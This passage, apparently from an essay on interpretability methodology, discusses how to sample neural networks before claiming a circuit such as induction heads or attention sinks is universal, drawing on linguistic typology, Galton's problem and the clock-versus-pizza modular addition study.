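# How to sample models and tasks before claiming that a neural-network mechanism is universal

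## Circuits, universality and the problem of related cases

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine and alter a trained neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its outputs. The result is typically a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for one behaviour under intervention. Because the work is slow, researchers usually find a circuit in one network or a handful, then often suggest that other networks contain it too. Mechanistic universality is the claim that different models perform a task by the same internal mechanism. Whether that claim is justified depends on which models the researchers studied, how many, and how closely related those models are.

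Linguists have faced a version of this problem for more than sixty years. They make general claims about human language from samples of languages, many of which descend from a common ancestor or have borrowed from their neighbours. Neural networks can also share an origin or include elements borrowed from other networks.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. At each position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token there. Each layer then adds to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running total, called the residual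 stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

The two kinds of component that add to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then copies information from the heavily weighted positions, transforms it and adds it to the stream at the current position. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream.

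Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the stream entering layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention heads have added their output. When the formula is applied at every layer, the final stream is the initial encoding plus the sum of everything the heads and MLP blocks have added. Circuits are tractable because each head's direct contribution is a separate term, which a researcher can delete or replace to see what happens.

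### The induction circuit

The best-known circuit in language models continues a repeated sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate it with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears early and "Mrs" comes round again later. A model with a working induction circuit raises its prediction of "Dursley" after the later "Mrs", on the strength of having met the pair before. If we pretend that each name is a single token, the steps are these:

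1. In an early layer, a previous-token head acts at the position of "Dursley". It puts its weight on the position just before, and adds to the stream at "Dursley" a record that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At the later "Mrs", a head in a deeper layer, the induction head proper, computes a query that matches any position carrying the record "preceded by Mrs". The position of "Dursley" carries it.
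3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position into the current stream, which raises the logit for "Dursley".

The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B] for any A and B, whatever they mean, so it works even on gibberish. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit. The rule also produces a characteristic mistake. Induction heads form during a short stretch of training, and afterwards the models are worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the paragraph, because "Dursley" followed every earlier "Mrs".

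The circuit needs two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the positions of "Dursley" and the later "Mrs" initially share no information, so a query has nothing to match until an earlier layer supplies it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, which accomplishes step 1 without an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change showed the marked improvement in in-context learning (the use of earlier text to predict later text) that ordinary one-layer models never develop.

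### Ablation and activation patching

To show that a circuit causes a behavior and is not merely active during it, researchers intervene on the circuit. One such intervention, ablation, replaces a component's output with zeros or an average value. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that zeroed every induction head in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters while they predicted synthetic token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in the two smaller models. In the largest, it dropped severely but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. This control is needed because losing any large part may well break a network.

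Activation patching is finer. The researcher replaces a component's output with the output the same component gave on a different text. Take "Mrs Dursley … Mrs" as the original text and "Mrs Potter … Mrs" as the altered one. Record what the induction head adds to the stream on the altered text, insert that into a run on the original, and let the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the head carries the name, the prediction should shift from "Dursley" towards "Potter". Barez and colleagues define the effect as

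s = M(original run) − M(patched run)

where M is any single-number measure of the behaviour, for instance the logit of "Dursley" minus the logit of "Potter". If M stands at 4 before the patch and at 1 after it, the effect is 3, and the head accounts for most of the preference. Path patching applies the same swap to a single connection between two components, which can show that the induction head depends on the previous-token head in particular.

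Researchers then test whether a proposed circuit is necessary, meaning that ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient, meaning that it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it takes its values from the altered text. Circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and they cite redundant pathways as one cause of the difficulty. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found such a pathway for copying text. When they ablated the heads that copy token by token, models began to paraphrase passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A separate set of induction heads, which copies whole lexical units, was still active. A single model may therefore have two mechanisms for repeating text, and two models could in principle share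 one and differ in the other.

### The universality hypothesis

The idea that circuits recur across networks is older than the work on circuits in language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers and put forward three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features, meaning directions in a layer's activations that respond to some property such as a curve, are the basic unit of a network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is that "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

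Their evidence for the last claim was thin, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and some other image networks. They said a proper test would characterise several features, show that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. They had modelled their three claims on Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong, so they knew their own could be wrong too.

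How researchers should study neural networks depends on how far universality holds. Olah and colleagues wrote that if it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society, study each from scratch, and hope that the models stopped changing every year. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that much interpretability work uses small models because they are easier to take apart, and relies on universality for the findings to carry over to the large models that people use. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) suggests that if small networks can learn the same task by circuits with nothing in common, a single large model might contain many unrelated circuits for one task.

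Olah and colleagues also allowed for worlds in between, where some lessons transfer and others do not. Most of the later evidence points there.

### Strong and weak universality

Researchers now distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues define weak universality as models converging on the same algorithm, even if they encode it differently. Strong universality means that their internal representations also converge. For the induction circuit, the weak claim is that other models also find the earlier occurrence and copy what came after it. The strong claim adds that they represent "preceded by Mrs" in essentially the same way.

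The terminology has changed, which can confuse readers of older papers. In 2023, *A Toy Model of Universality* distinguished strong universality, in which the same features *and circuits* arise in all similarly trained models, from weak universality, in which models share only underlying principles that each implements somewhat arbitrarily. By these definitions, two models that run the same algorithm through different circuits satisfy only the weak form.

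The experiment behind the 2023 distinction shows why it might be useful. The networks had to learn group operations, which include combining symmetries. One example is finding the single move that gives the same result as rotating a triangle and then flipping it. Mathematicians can write such moves as matrices in several distinct ways. The trained networks consistently used one general algorithm built on these matrices, but the sets of matrices they used varied considerably from network to network. *A Toy Model of Universality* concludes that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand behaviour across networks.

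How different two networks look also depends on the level at which one compares them, such as their circuits or the geometry of their internal values. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on the same data for modular addition, (a + b) mod n, had learned disjoint circuits, which seemed to be a clear counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* later derived closed-form equations for what the networks compute and found that all the architectures it covered use the same class of manifolds, the curved shapes on which a network's internal values lie.

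Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating a model's whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs that differ only in their random seed to settle on the same axes. A version of strong universality that required identical coordinates would fail for a reason unrelated to mechanisms. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), whose evidence comes from toy transformers and the small language model Pythia-70m, proposes counting features as shared whenever some rotation lines them up. That criterion seems right, if incomplete.

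*What, Where, and How* (2026) tests two code models on the same two programming languages. The same concepts have dedicated circuitry in both models, but the models differ in where the processing happens and how the circuits build up over the layers. The paper acknowledges that comparing two models cannot show why they differ, because their training data, architecture, initial parameters and course of training all vary together. Adding models chosen so that one factor changes at a time would help explain the differences, whereas dissecting the same two more carefully would not.

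Barez and colleagues judge that the literature as a whole supports weak universality, because attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, tasks and scales. They find less support for strong universality. The evidence for it usually comes from numerical measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Both judgments assume that a pattern seen in several models is stronger evidence than a pattern seen in one. This is usually true, and linguists have had to work out with some care how much stronger the evidence is.

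### What a language universal is

Linguistic typologists classify languages by their structure and look for language universals, which are properties that all or most languages share. The modern field began with a 1963 paper by Joseph Greenberg. Jäger (2026) recounts in *Computational Typology* that Greenberg examined 30 languages and stated 45 universals. The fourth reads: "With overwhelmingly greater than chance frequency, languages with normal SOV order are postpositional."

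Japanese has subject-object-verb (SOV) order, as in "Taro the book read". It also has postpositions, which do the job of English prepositions but come after the noun, so "from Tokyo" becomes "Tokyo from". Greenberg claims that SOV languages have postpositions far more often than chance would predict. This is a statistical universal, not an absolute one, because there are exceptions such as Persian, which puts its verb last but has prepositions. It is also conditional, because it covers only SOV languages. Claims about circuits often have the same form. "Transformers with at least two attention layers, trained on text, develop induction heads" is a conditional universal about networks, and Olsson and colleagues based their case for it on 34 transformers.

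Linguistic typology also shows how narrow experience can make researchers overconfident about universals. *The myth of language universals* (Evans and Levinson, 2009) gives counterexamples to each of a list of supposedly uncontroversial universals, among them auxiliary verbs, verb endings for tense, and a fixed word order or case endings to tell subject from object. Evans and Levinson blamed the mistake partly on the fact that most cognitive scientists speak only the familiar European languages, "all close cousins in structure". Fewer than a tenth of the world's languages have a full grammar and dictionary, and according to Evans and Levinson, almost every newly described language still brings surprises. A researcher who has dissected three or four popular open models has similarly narrow experience.

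### Galton's problem

Closely related cases narrow a sample's range and also inflate its number of apparently independent cases. Languages may resemble each other because they inherited a feature from a common ancestor, or because their speakers lived side by side and one group borrowed it from the other. Either way, the languages did not develop the feature independently, so ordinary statistical tests, which assume independent cases, overstate the evidence. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1888 when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent rules across societies. The *Journal of the Anthropological Institute* printed Galton's *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* the following year.

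Suppose, as an invented example, that word order has no bearing on postpositions and that each language has them with probability one half. Ten unrelated verb-final languages would then all have postpositions with probability (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, so finding ten out of ten would be good grounds to reject chance as the explanation. Now suppose instead that all ten descend from one verb-final language with postpositions, and that every daughter language kept both features. Ten out of ten then has a probability of one half, because chance only determined whether the ancestor had postpositions, and the ten languages provide as much evidence about Greenberg's claim as their ancestor would have provided alone.

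Actual families are less tidy because daughter languages change. If one of them moves its verb forward and soon after replaces its postpositions with prepositions, that is new evidence that the two traits are linked. Ten related languages therefore count as more than one independent case but fewer than ten. Evans and Levinson write, "The more closely two languages are related, the less independent they are." By their figures, the world's 7,000 or so languages fall into 300 to 400 groups with no demonstrated relationship between them, which is a much smaller number to generalise from.

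Jäger examines Hay and Bauer's 2007 report that languages with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds. The correlation looks very strong worldwide, but small populations and small sound inventories are both concentrated in Australia and Oceania and in the Americas. Within each large region the trend is weak, and it is positive in some regions and negative in others. Much of the apparent pattern across many languages may therefore be a difference between a few regions. Jäger leaves open whether the correlation would survive a proper correction, and does not claim to have refuted Hay and Bauer.

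Models can be related, just as languages can. For example, a developer trains a base model on a large body of text and releases its weights. Ten teams each fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as conversations, contracts or Python code. A researcher then finds the induction circuit in all ten fine-tuned models.

Because the ten models share a base model, they provide something close to a single observation of whether training a transformer *produces* the circuit. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed through training, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for a large model is perhaps the first one or two per cent of the run. The circuit was therefore almost certainly in place before any of the ten teams began fine-tuning. The ten models do show that fine-tuning tends to leave the circuit intact.

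Shared descent may show up in how the heads are numbered. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so their numbering is arbitrary. If the induction head is head 7 of layer 5 in all ten models, the obvious explanation is inheritance, because nothing would make ten separate training runs give it the same head number.

A new model may also borrow habits from an existing one if a developer trains it on text that the existing model generated, even though the two share no weights. Even models from rival companies may have learned from much the same web pages.

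This argument relies on an analogy, since Jäger and Evans and Levinson write about languages, and the analogy is imperfect in a way that favours interpretability. Linguists can't rerun the history of Japanese, but researchers can retrain a small transformer from a new random start and get a case that shares no weights with the last one, although few could afford to do this with the largest models. The analogy is closest for fine-tuned copies of a model, which start with the same weights. Shared training data is harder to classify, because the universality hypothesis is usually stated for similar networks trained on similar data. If the claim is that models trained on English web text develop induction heads, the shared data is part of the claim, but for a claim about transformers in general, it is a source of dependence between cases that has to be dealt with.

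## Stating the claim and the population it covers

Before choosing any models, a researcher has to decide which models the claim will cover. "Ablating these heads stops GPT-2 from copying names" is about one network, while "Language models copy names with these heads" is about many, most of which nobody has examined. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which studies a sample to draw conclusions about a population, meaning every case the conclusion covers. Trott argues that work on circuits mostly aims to be nomothetic, but that the field has no agreed principles for deciding which other models a finding extends to or what a representative sample of language models would look like.

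### Whether to generalise at all

One objection is that interpretability need only describe individual models. Trott concedes that generalisation would then not be a concern, but replies that the field has long treated universal circuits as a goal, and that the work becomes much more tractable if they exist. This is a fair description of the field's ambitions, but not every study has to share them. A team that checks one deployed model for a hidden behaviour doesn't need to test others, provided that it reports a result about that model. It is a problem if a study gathers evidence about one model but its abstract describes language models in general.

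Another objection is that automated circuit-finding will make generalisation unnecessary, because researchers could run the software on each new model. Trott replies that a theory of which models share mechanisms also explains what makes models alike, and so is a measure of the field's progress. Automation would also produce descriptions of a vast number of models, and researchers would need concepts for comparing them. Nor can researchers run the software on models that do not exist yet or whose developers keep the weights private, and those are often the models people most want to know about. If anything, automation helps researchers generalise, because it makes larger samples practical.

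### What counts as one model

Trott defines a model instance, written m_(A,θ,D), as a system with an architecture A, initial parameters θ and a training dataset D. Two runs that use the same code and text but start from different random weights are two instances. Trott notes that the definition could include further dimensions, such as the prompts. It could also include the point at which training stops, since a circuit may be missing early in a run and present later.

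Ten fine-tuned copies of one base model count as ten instances, even though they are not independent cases. Researchers can still use the definition to state a population precisely by saying which of A, θ and D may vary, and how far.

### A ladder of scopes

Trott does not rank populations by width, but letting the three parts of the definition vary in turn gives a rough ladder.

| Scope of the claim | What varies | Evidence it needs |
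|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | Only the prompts | Interventions on that checkpoint, over a stated set of prompts |
| All seeds of one recipe | Initial parameters, and usually the order of the data | Several runs that differ only in seed, with a count of how many have the circuit |
| A model family | Initial parameters and size, sometimes details of the data | Several sizes, preferably with several seeds at each |
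| Current open transformers | Everything, within what developers have released | A dated list of models, and a sample spread over unrelated ones |
| All transformers | Everything, as long as the network is a transformer | Deliberate attempts to train exceptions, and for an exceptionless claim a proof |
| Any network trained on the task | The type of network as well | The same, with recurrent and other non-transformer networks included |

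Even a claim about one checkpoint generalises over prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the tested conditions, but not that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal). Joshi and colleagues want authors to name the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they used and the conditions under which the result should transfer.

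Trott compared attention heads across seeds in Pythia, a family of openly released English language models with nine published seeds at each of several sizes. In four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token. They emerged at about the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but their position varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they were usually in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. The claim that these heads form by about 2 billion tokens therefore generalises over seeds, whereas the claim that a head is in layer 3 describes one network. Timing and position are two of several properties Trott suggests comparing between circuits. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, and every run used the same training data. The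 result therefore supports only a claim about attention patterns in the Pythia family.

An advantage of limiting a claim to current open transformers is that the whole population could be listed. But Trott points out that developers release models for research or commercial reasons, so the released models are not a representative sample of possible models. The list also changes every month, so a claim at this scope needs a date.

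### One claim at three scopes

Take the sentence "Language models use induction heads to continue repeated text." It leaves open which models it covers, what "use" means and what would count against it. Here are three replacements, with invented results:

- **One checkpoint.** "In the final checkpoint of one Pythia-160M run, zeroing the five strongest induction heads cuts accuracy on repeated random tokens from 90 to 20 per cent. Zeroing five random heads cuts it to 88."
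- **All seeds of one recipe.** "The Pythia-160M recipe reliably produces heads that pass this test. We found them in all nine seeds."
- **Current open transformers.** "Most open transformer language models available in December 2026 have heads that pass this test. We found them in 18 of 20 models, no two of which share weights or a developer."

A tenth seed without such heads would be evidence against the second version but not the first. The third version uses the word "most" and already includes two exceptions.

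### Absolute, statistical and implicational universals

Even once the population is chosen, the word "most" leaves open how many of its members have to fit. An absolute universal allows no exceptions. A mechanistic example is the attention sink, the large share of attention that many transformers put on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, wrote that sinks "exist universally" in auto-regressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. They found sinks in five families of models, and in a model as small as 14 million parameters. In LLaMA3-8B, 99 per cent of the heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

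A statistical universal, like Greenberg's on postpositions, allows exceptions. Trott found that larger Pythia models tended to develop previous-token heads slightly earlier than smaller ones, and that the larger models' heads ended up stronger. If this pattern held across many unrelated model families, it would be a statistical universal, and one small model that developed the heads early would not refute it.

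Conditional universals, of the form "if a language has X, it has Y", are also called implicational. A possible example for networks, based on the induction circuit, is that if a transformer has an induction head, it has a previous-token head in an earlier layer. This claim does not require any transformer to have either head. Some implicational universals are absolute, such as Greenberg's third, which holds that languages with verb-subject-object order "are always prepositional". The induction example probably fails as an absolute universal, because Olsson and colleagues altered the keys in some one-layer models so that the models no longer needed the earlier head.

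### Dryer's argument about testability

Dryer (1998), in *Why Statistical Universals are Better than Absolute Universals*, argues that statistical universals are more scientific than absolute ones, although absolute universals can seem more scientific because a single exception refutes them. Dryer calls a hypothesis falsifiable if conceivable data would show it to be false, and testable if it is falsifiable and other conceivable data would show it to be true.

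One counterexample would refute an absolute universal about all possible human languages, but no number of conforming languages can prove it, because an exception may lie outside the set examined. Many languages died out before anyone described them, and others could have existed but never did. All 50 languages in Dryer's data that form comparatives in the order "Juan than older" had postpositions, but Dryer concluded only that such languages *tend* to have them.

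Evidence can support or contradict a statistical universal. Many linguists had written that languages with the object before the verb tend to put adjectives before nouns, but Dryer's counts leaned the other way. The same database strongly supported Greenberg's claim about verb-final languages and postpositions, by 112 groups of related languages to 7. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims. Dryer's standard also requires that evidence be able to support a claim.

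The argument rests partly on the observation that common types of language grade into rare ones, with no clear boundary between the rare and the impossible. In 1977 Geoffrey Pullum argued that there was no evidence for languages that normally put the object first, and offered an explanation for their absence. Shortly afterwards Desmond Derbyshire published evidence that Hixkaryana, spoken in Brazil, is such a language. Dryer allows that scientists may be justified in inferring a law where phenomena stop at a clear boundary, as they often do in physics.

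Piantadosi and Gibson (2013), in *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals*, calculate that enough independent languages without an exception could statistically justify an absolute universal, which softens Dryer's conclusion in principle. Bickel, in *Beyond universals*, cites their rule of thumb of at least 500 independent languages. The standard database of language structures has only 212 families, and even those are not fully independent, so Dryer's conclusion still holds in practice.

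Dryer also warns against adding conditions to a universal just to remove its exceptions. Languages that put the verb before the object nearly always put relative clauses after the noun, and the only exceptions in Dryer's data were the Chinese languages, which are tonal. Limiting the claim to languages without tone therefore removes the exceptions, but there is little reason to think that tone affects relative clauses.

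Dryer still thinks an absolute statement can be useful as a hypothesis, because it provokes other people to look for exceptions, and as an accurate summary of the data so far. But in Dryer's view, it cannot be justified as a claim about what people will find.

### Does the argument carry over to networks?

Linguists have to wait for someone to describe a language that breaks a proposed universal, as Hixkaryana did, whereas interpretability researchers can try to train a model that breaks one. Gu and colleagues did this with their own claim that attention sinks "exist universally" in auto-regressive language models. Ordinary attention uses softmax, which forces a head's weights at each position to add up to one, so the head must attend somewhere even when doing so isn't useful. When Gu and colleagues trained models with a sigmoid function that lacks this constraint, no sinks appeared in models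 of up to a billion parameters. Their claim was a good summary of the released models they examined, but it is false of auto-regressive language models as a class.

Other changes also produce exceptions. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a gate on each head's output eliminates sinks in models of 1 billion and 15 billion parameters, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, though this evidence covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Those limits weaken any claim that gating always works, but the exceptions still refute the claim that all models have attention sinks.

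The claim that transformers with at least two attention layers develop induction heads when trained on text also has exceptions. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained two-layer models on a billion tokens of English web text. Models that saw 16 or fewer tokens at a time formed no induction heads.

It would be easy to patch the universal with "if the data contain enough repetition", and Dryer's example of tone is a reason to distrust such patches. But nobody can remove tone from Chinese to see what happens to its relative clauses, and researchers *can* change the repetition in a training set. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text while varying two quantities. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the context. Reliability, P_B, is the probability that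 the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed above a boundary close to

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

If a tenth of tokens are repeats, the same successor has to follow about 37 per cent of the time; if only a hundredth are, about 89 per cent. The exact curve comes from one small architecture with a context of 64 tokens, and each setting was run only once. Still, the added condition has experimental support, which the condition about tone could never have.

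Training models on demand makes absolute universals easier to refute, and it lets researchers test implicational ones by setting X and checking for Y. It does not make absolute universals easier to confirm from cases, because no laboratory can train every possible transformer. The possible transformers also include networks that training might never produce, since *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives instructions for building transformers by hand, including ones with induction heads. A claim that covers only transformers produced by training should state that limit.

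A statistical universal such as "most transformers have attention sinks" has no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies which transformers it covers, because a laboratory could change the proportion next week by training a thousand sigmoid models. Bickel (2014), in *On Edge*, raises a milder form of this worry about languages, since nobody knows which structures disappeared when human populations shrank tens of thousands of years ago. The problem hardly arises for seeds of one recipe, because the random-number generator supplies a definite distribution to sample from, and a claim about frequency can be tested in both directions, as Dryer wanted. For a claim about all transformers, the researcher has to specify a range of recipes and sample from it.

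Because a transformer is a mathematical object, researchers can sometimes establish an absolute universal by proving what every transformer in a class must do. Linguists mostly lack this option. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can perform the induction task on n tokens only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the length of the vectors and p is the number of bits of precision.

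In the proof, Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants one of them. They interleave Alice's bits with markers that Bob chooses, with a "?" just before the bit he wants and another at the end. A network that can do the induction task will output the bit that followed the first "?". If the network has a single attention layer, Bob can work out this output himself once Alice sends him a summary of her tokens' contribution to each head, which takes about m × p bits per head. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so no message shorter than her whole list can work every time. The summaries together must therefore be at least as long as the list, which is about half of the input. A two-layer transformer can do the task with only a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector length and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

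*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that sinks are necessary for a task in which the network must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately enough must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position, with probability as close to one as desired. For deeper models, the paper proves only that at least one layer must do so at some position. Attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the same task without a sink.

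These proofs confirm absolute universals without examining any trained models, which no sample could do, but they cover only narrow cases. Ran-Milo's theorem covers networks that solve one artificial task, and its relevance to real language models depends on whether their heads do something similar. Ran-Milo points to a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Finding out how many other heads work this way requires sampling trained models.

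## Deciding what counts as the same mechanism

To report that 18 of 20 models share a mechanism, a researcher needs a rule for deciding when two models share one. Any two circuits are alike in some ways and different in others, so a researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the results can often get the answer they wanted. Researchers therefore have to set the rule beforehand, and it has to be one that a model could either pass or fail.

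### Rules that are too loose or too strict

One way to show that a network runs an algorithm is to find a map between the network's internal values and the algorithm's variables. The two match if changing the internal values has the effect that the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be any function, then under mild conditions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm. In its experiments, even untrained networks with random weights matched almost perfectly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) concludes that with no limits on the map, every neural network implements every algorithm. A claim that a mechanism is universal is then true but trivial, because the models share every other mechanism too.

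Comparing weights directly has the opposite fault, because almost no two training runs would share a mechanism by that standard. Many MLP blocks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. If someone doubles the weights coming into such a neuron and halves the weights going out, the network still computes the same thing. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) points out that this kind of rescaling, along with reordering neurons, makes direct weight comparison a poor guide to whether two networks do the same thing, especially if they were trained differently.

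Most usable rules fall between these, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the trade-off. The more an interpretation compresses a network, the more implementations fit it, so "it copies repeated text" fits many networks while a list of every weight fits only one.

Two quick checks will catch the worst rules for matching mechanisms before any real comparison starts. A network with random weights should fail, and a copy of the original model should pass even after its heads are renumbered and its neurons rescaled without changing what the model computes. Many rules, some stricter than others, will satisfy both checks, and how strict the rule should be depends on the claim.

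### Trott's five axes

Trott proposes five axes along which circuits in different models might correspond. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers generalise about cell types by their function, timing and connections even though individual nervous systems differ. Here are the axes applied to induction heads, with thresholds invented for illustration.

| Axis | What corresponds | A criterion someone could check |
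|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | On repeated random tokens, the head gives at least 0.4 of its attention to the token after the earlier occurrence, and raises that token's logit |
| Developmental | When it forms in training | The head first passes the functional test between 2 and 10 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where it is | The head is between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through the layers |
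| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Ablating previous-token heads in earlier layers at least halves the head's attention to the right token |
| Configurational | Its geometry in the weights or activations | After one rotation fitted on other texts, the head's output points in nearly the same direction as in the reference model |

Trott regards function as the minimum standard and the other axes as additional. To the objection that function alone is enough, Trott partly agrees, since different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, but replies that learning that two circuits do the same job and form at different times is still informative. Agreement on several axes also makes it more plausible that the circuits are the same.

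Matching function alone seems too weak to support a claim about mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues altered the keys in one-layer models, which could then continue repeated text without a previous-token head. These models pass the functional test but fail the relational one, and most people would say that they do the same thing by a different mechanism. Requiring the same position is probably too strict, because the heads Trott studied appeared in different layers across seeds.

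### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition shows how much can depend on the rule for deciding whether two mechanisms are the same. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. A clock face uses modulus 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with modulus 59 and reported two different algorithms in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

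Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle, with consecutive numbers 30 degrees apart. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, which has coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network, adds the angles:

1. It multiplies coordinates to get the position of the sum. The first coordinate is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5.
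2. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1.
3. Each candidate answer c gets the logit cos(30° × (a + b − c)). This is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, on the far side of the circle.

The pizza algorithm never multiplies the inputs:

1. It averages the two points, which gives (0.25, 0.07). This midpoint is inside the circle, at an angle of 15 degrees.
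2. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. For 0 and 1 the midpoint is also at 15 degrees, and for 5 and 8 it is at 195 degrees, on the opposite side. Each answer therefore owns a pair of opposite slices.
3. Doubling the angle merges the two slices, since twice 15 and twice 195 degrees both point to 30 degrees. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. One simple version turns (0.25, 0.07) into (0.18, 0.09), which is at 27 degrees, and the nearest number is 1.

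The pizza's logits are |cos(30° × (a − b)/2)| × cos(30° × (a + b − c)). The first factor is the extra one, and it equals the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, so the logits for different answers are closer together. For 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 the midpoint is at the centre and the factor is zero, so a single circle can't distinguish these sums. Networks solve this by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, and with three circles it was 91.4 per cent.

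The extra factor also provides a test. In a pizza, the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues defined distance irrelevance as

q = (average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same difference) / (its spread over all pairs)

where spread means standard deviation. A pure pizza scores 0. Their example network with constant attention, which weights both inputs equally, scored 0.17, and their example with ordinary learnable attention scored 0.85. They then trained many networks with attention set between these extremes and saw a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention became stronger.

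Two details of Zhong and colleagues' rule for telling the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm affect the count. They gave 0.4 as the typical boundary but drew their dividing lines with a cut-off of 0.6, so a network that scores 0.5 could get either label. They also limited the main comparison to networks whose inputs formed clean circles, which left out most of the networks they trained. Only about 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones met this condition.

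### One algorithm or two?

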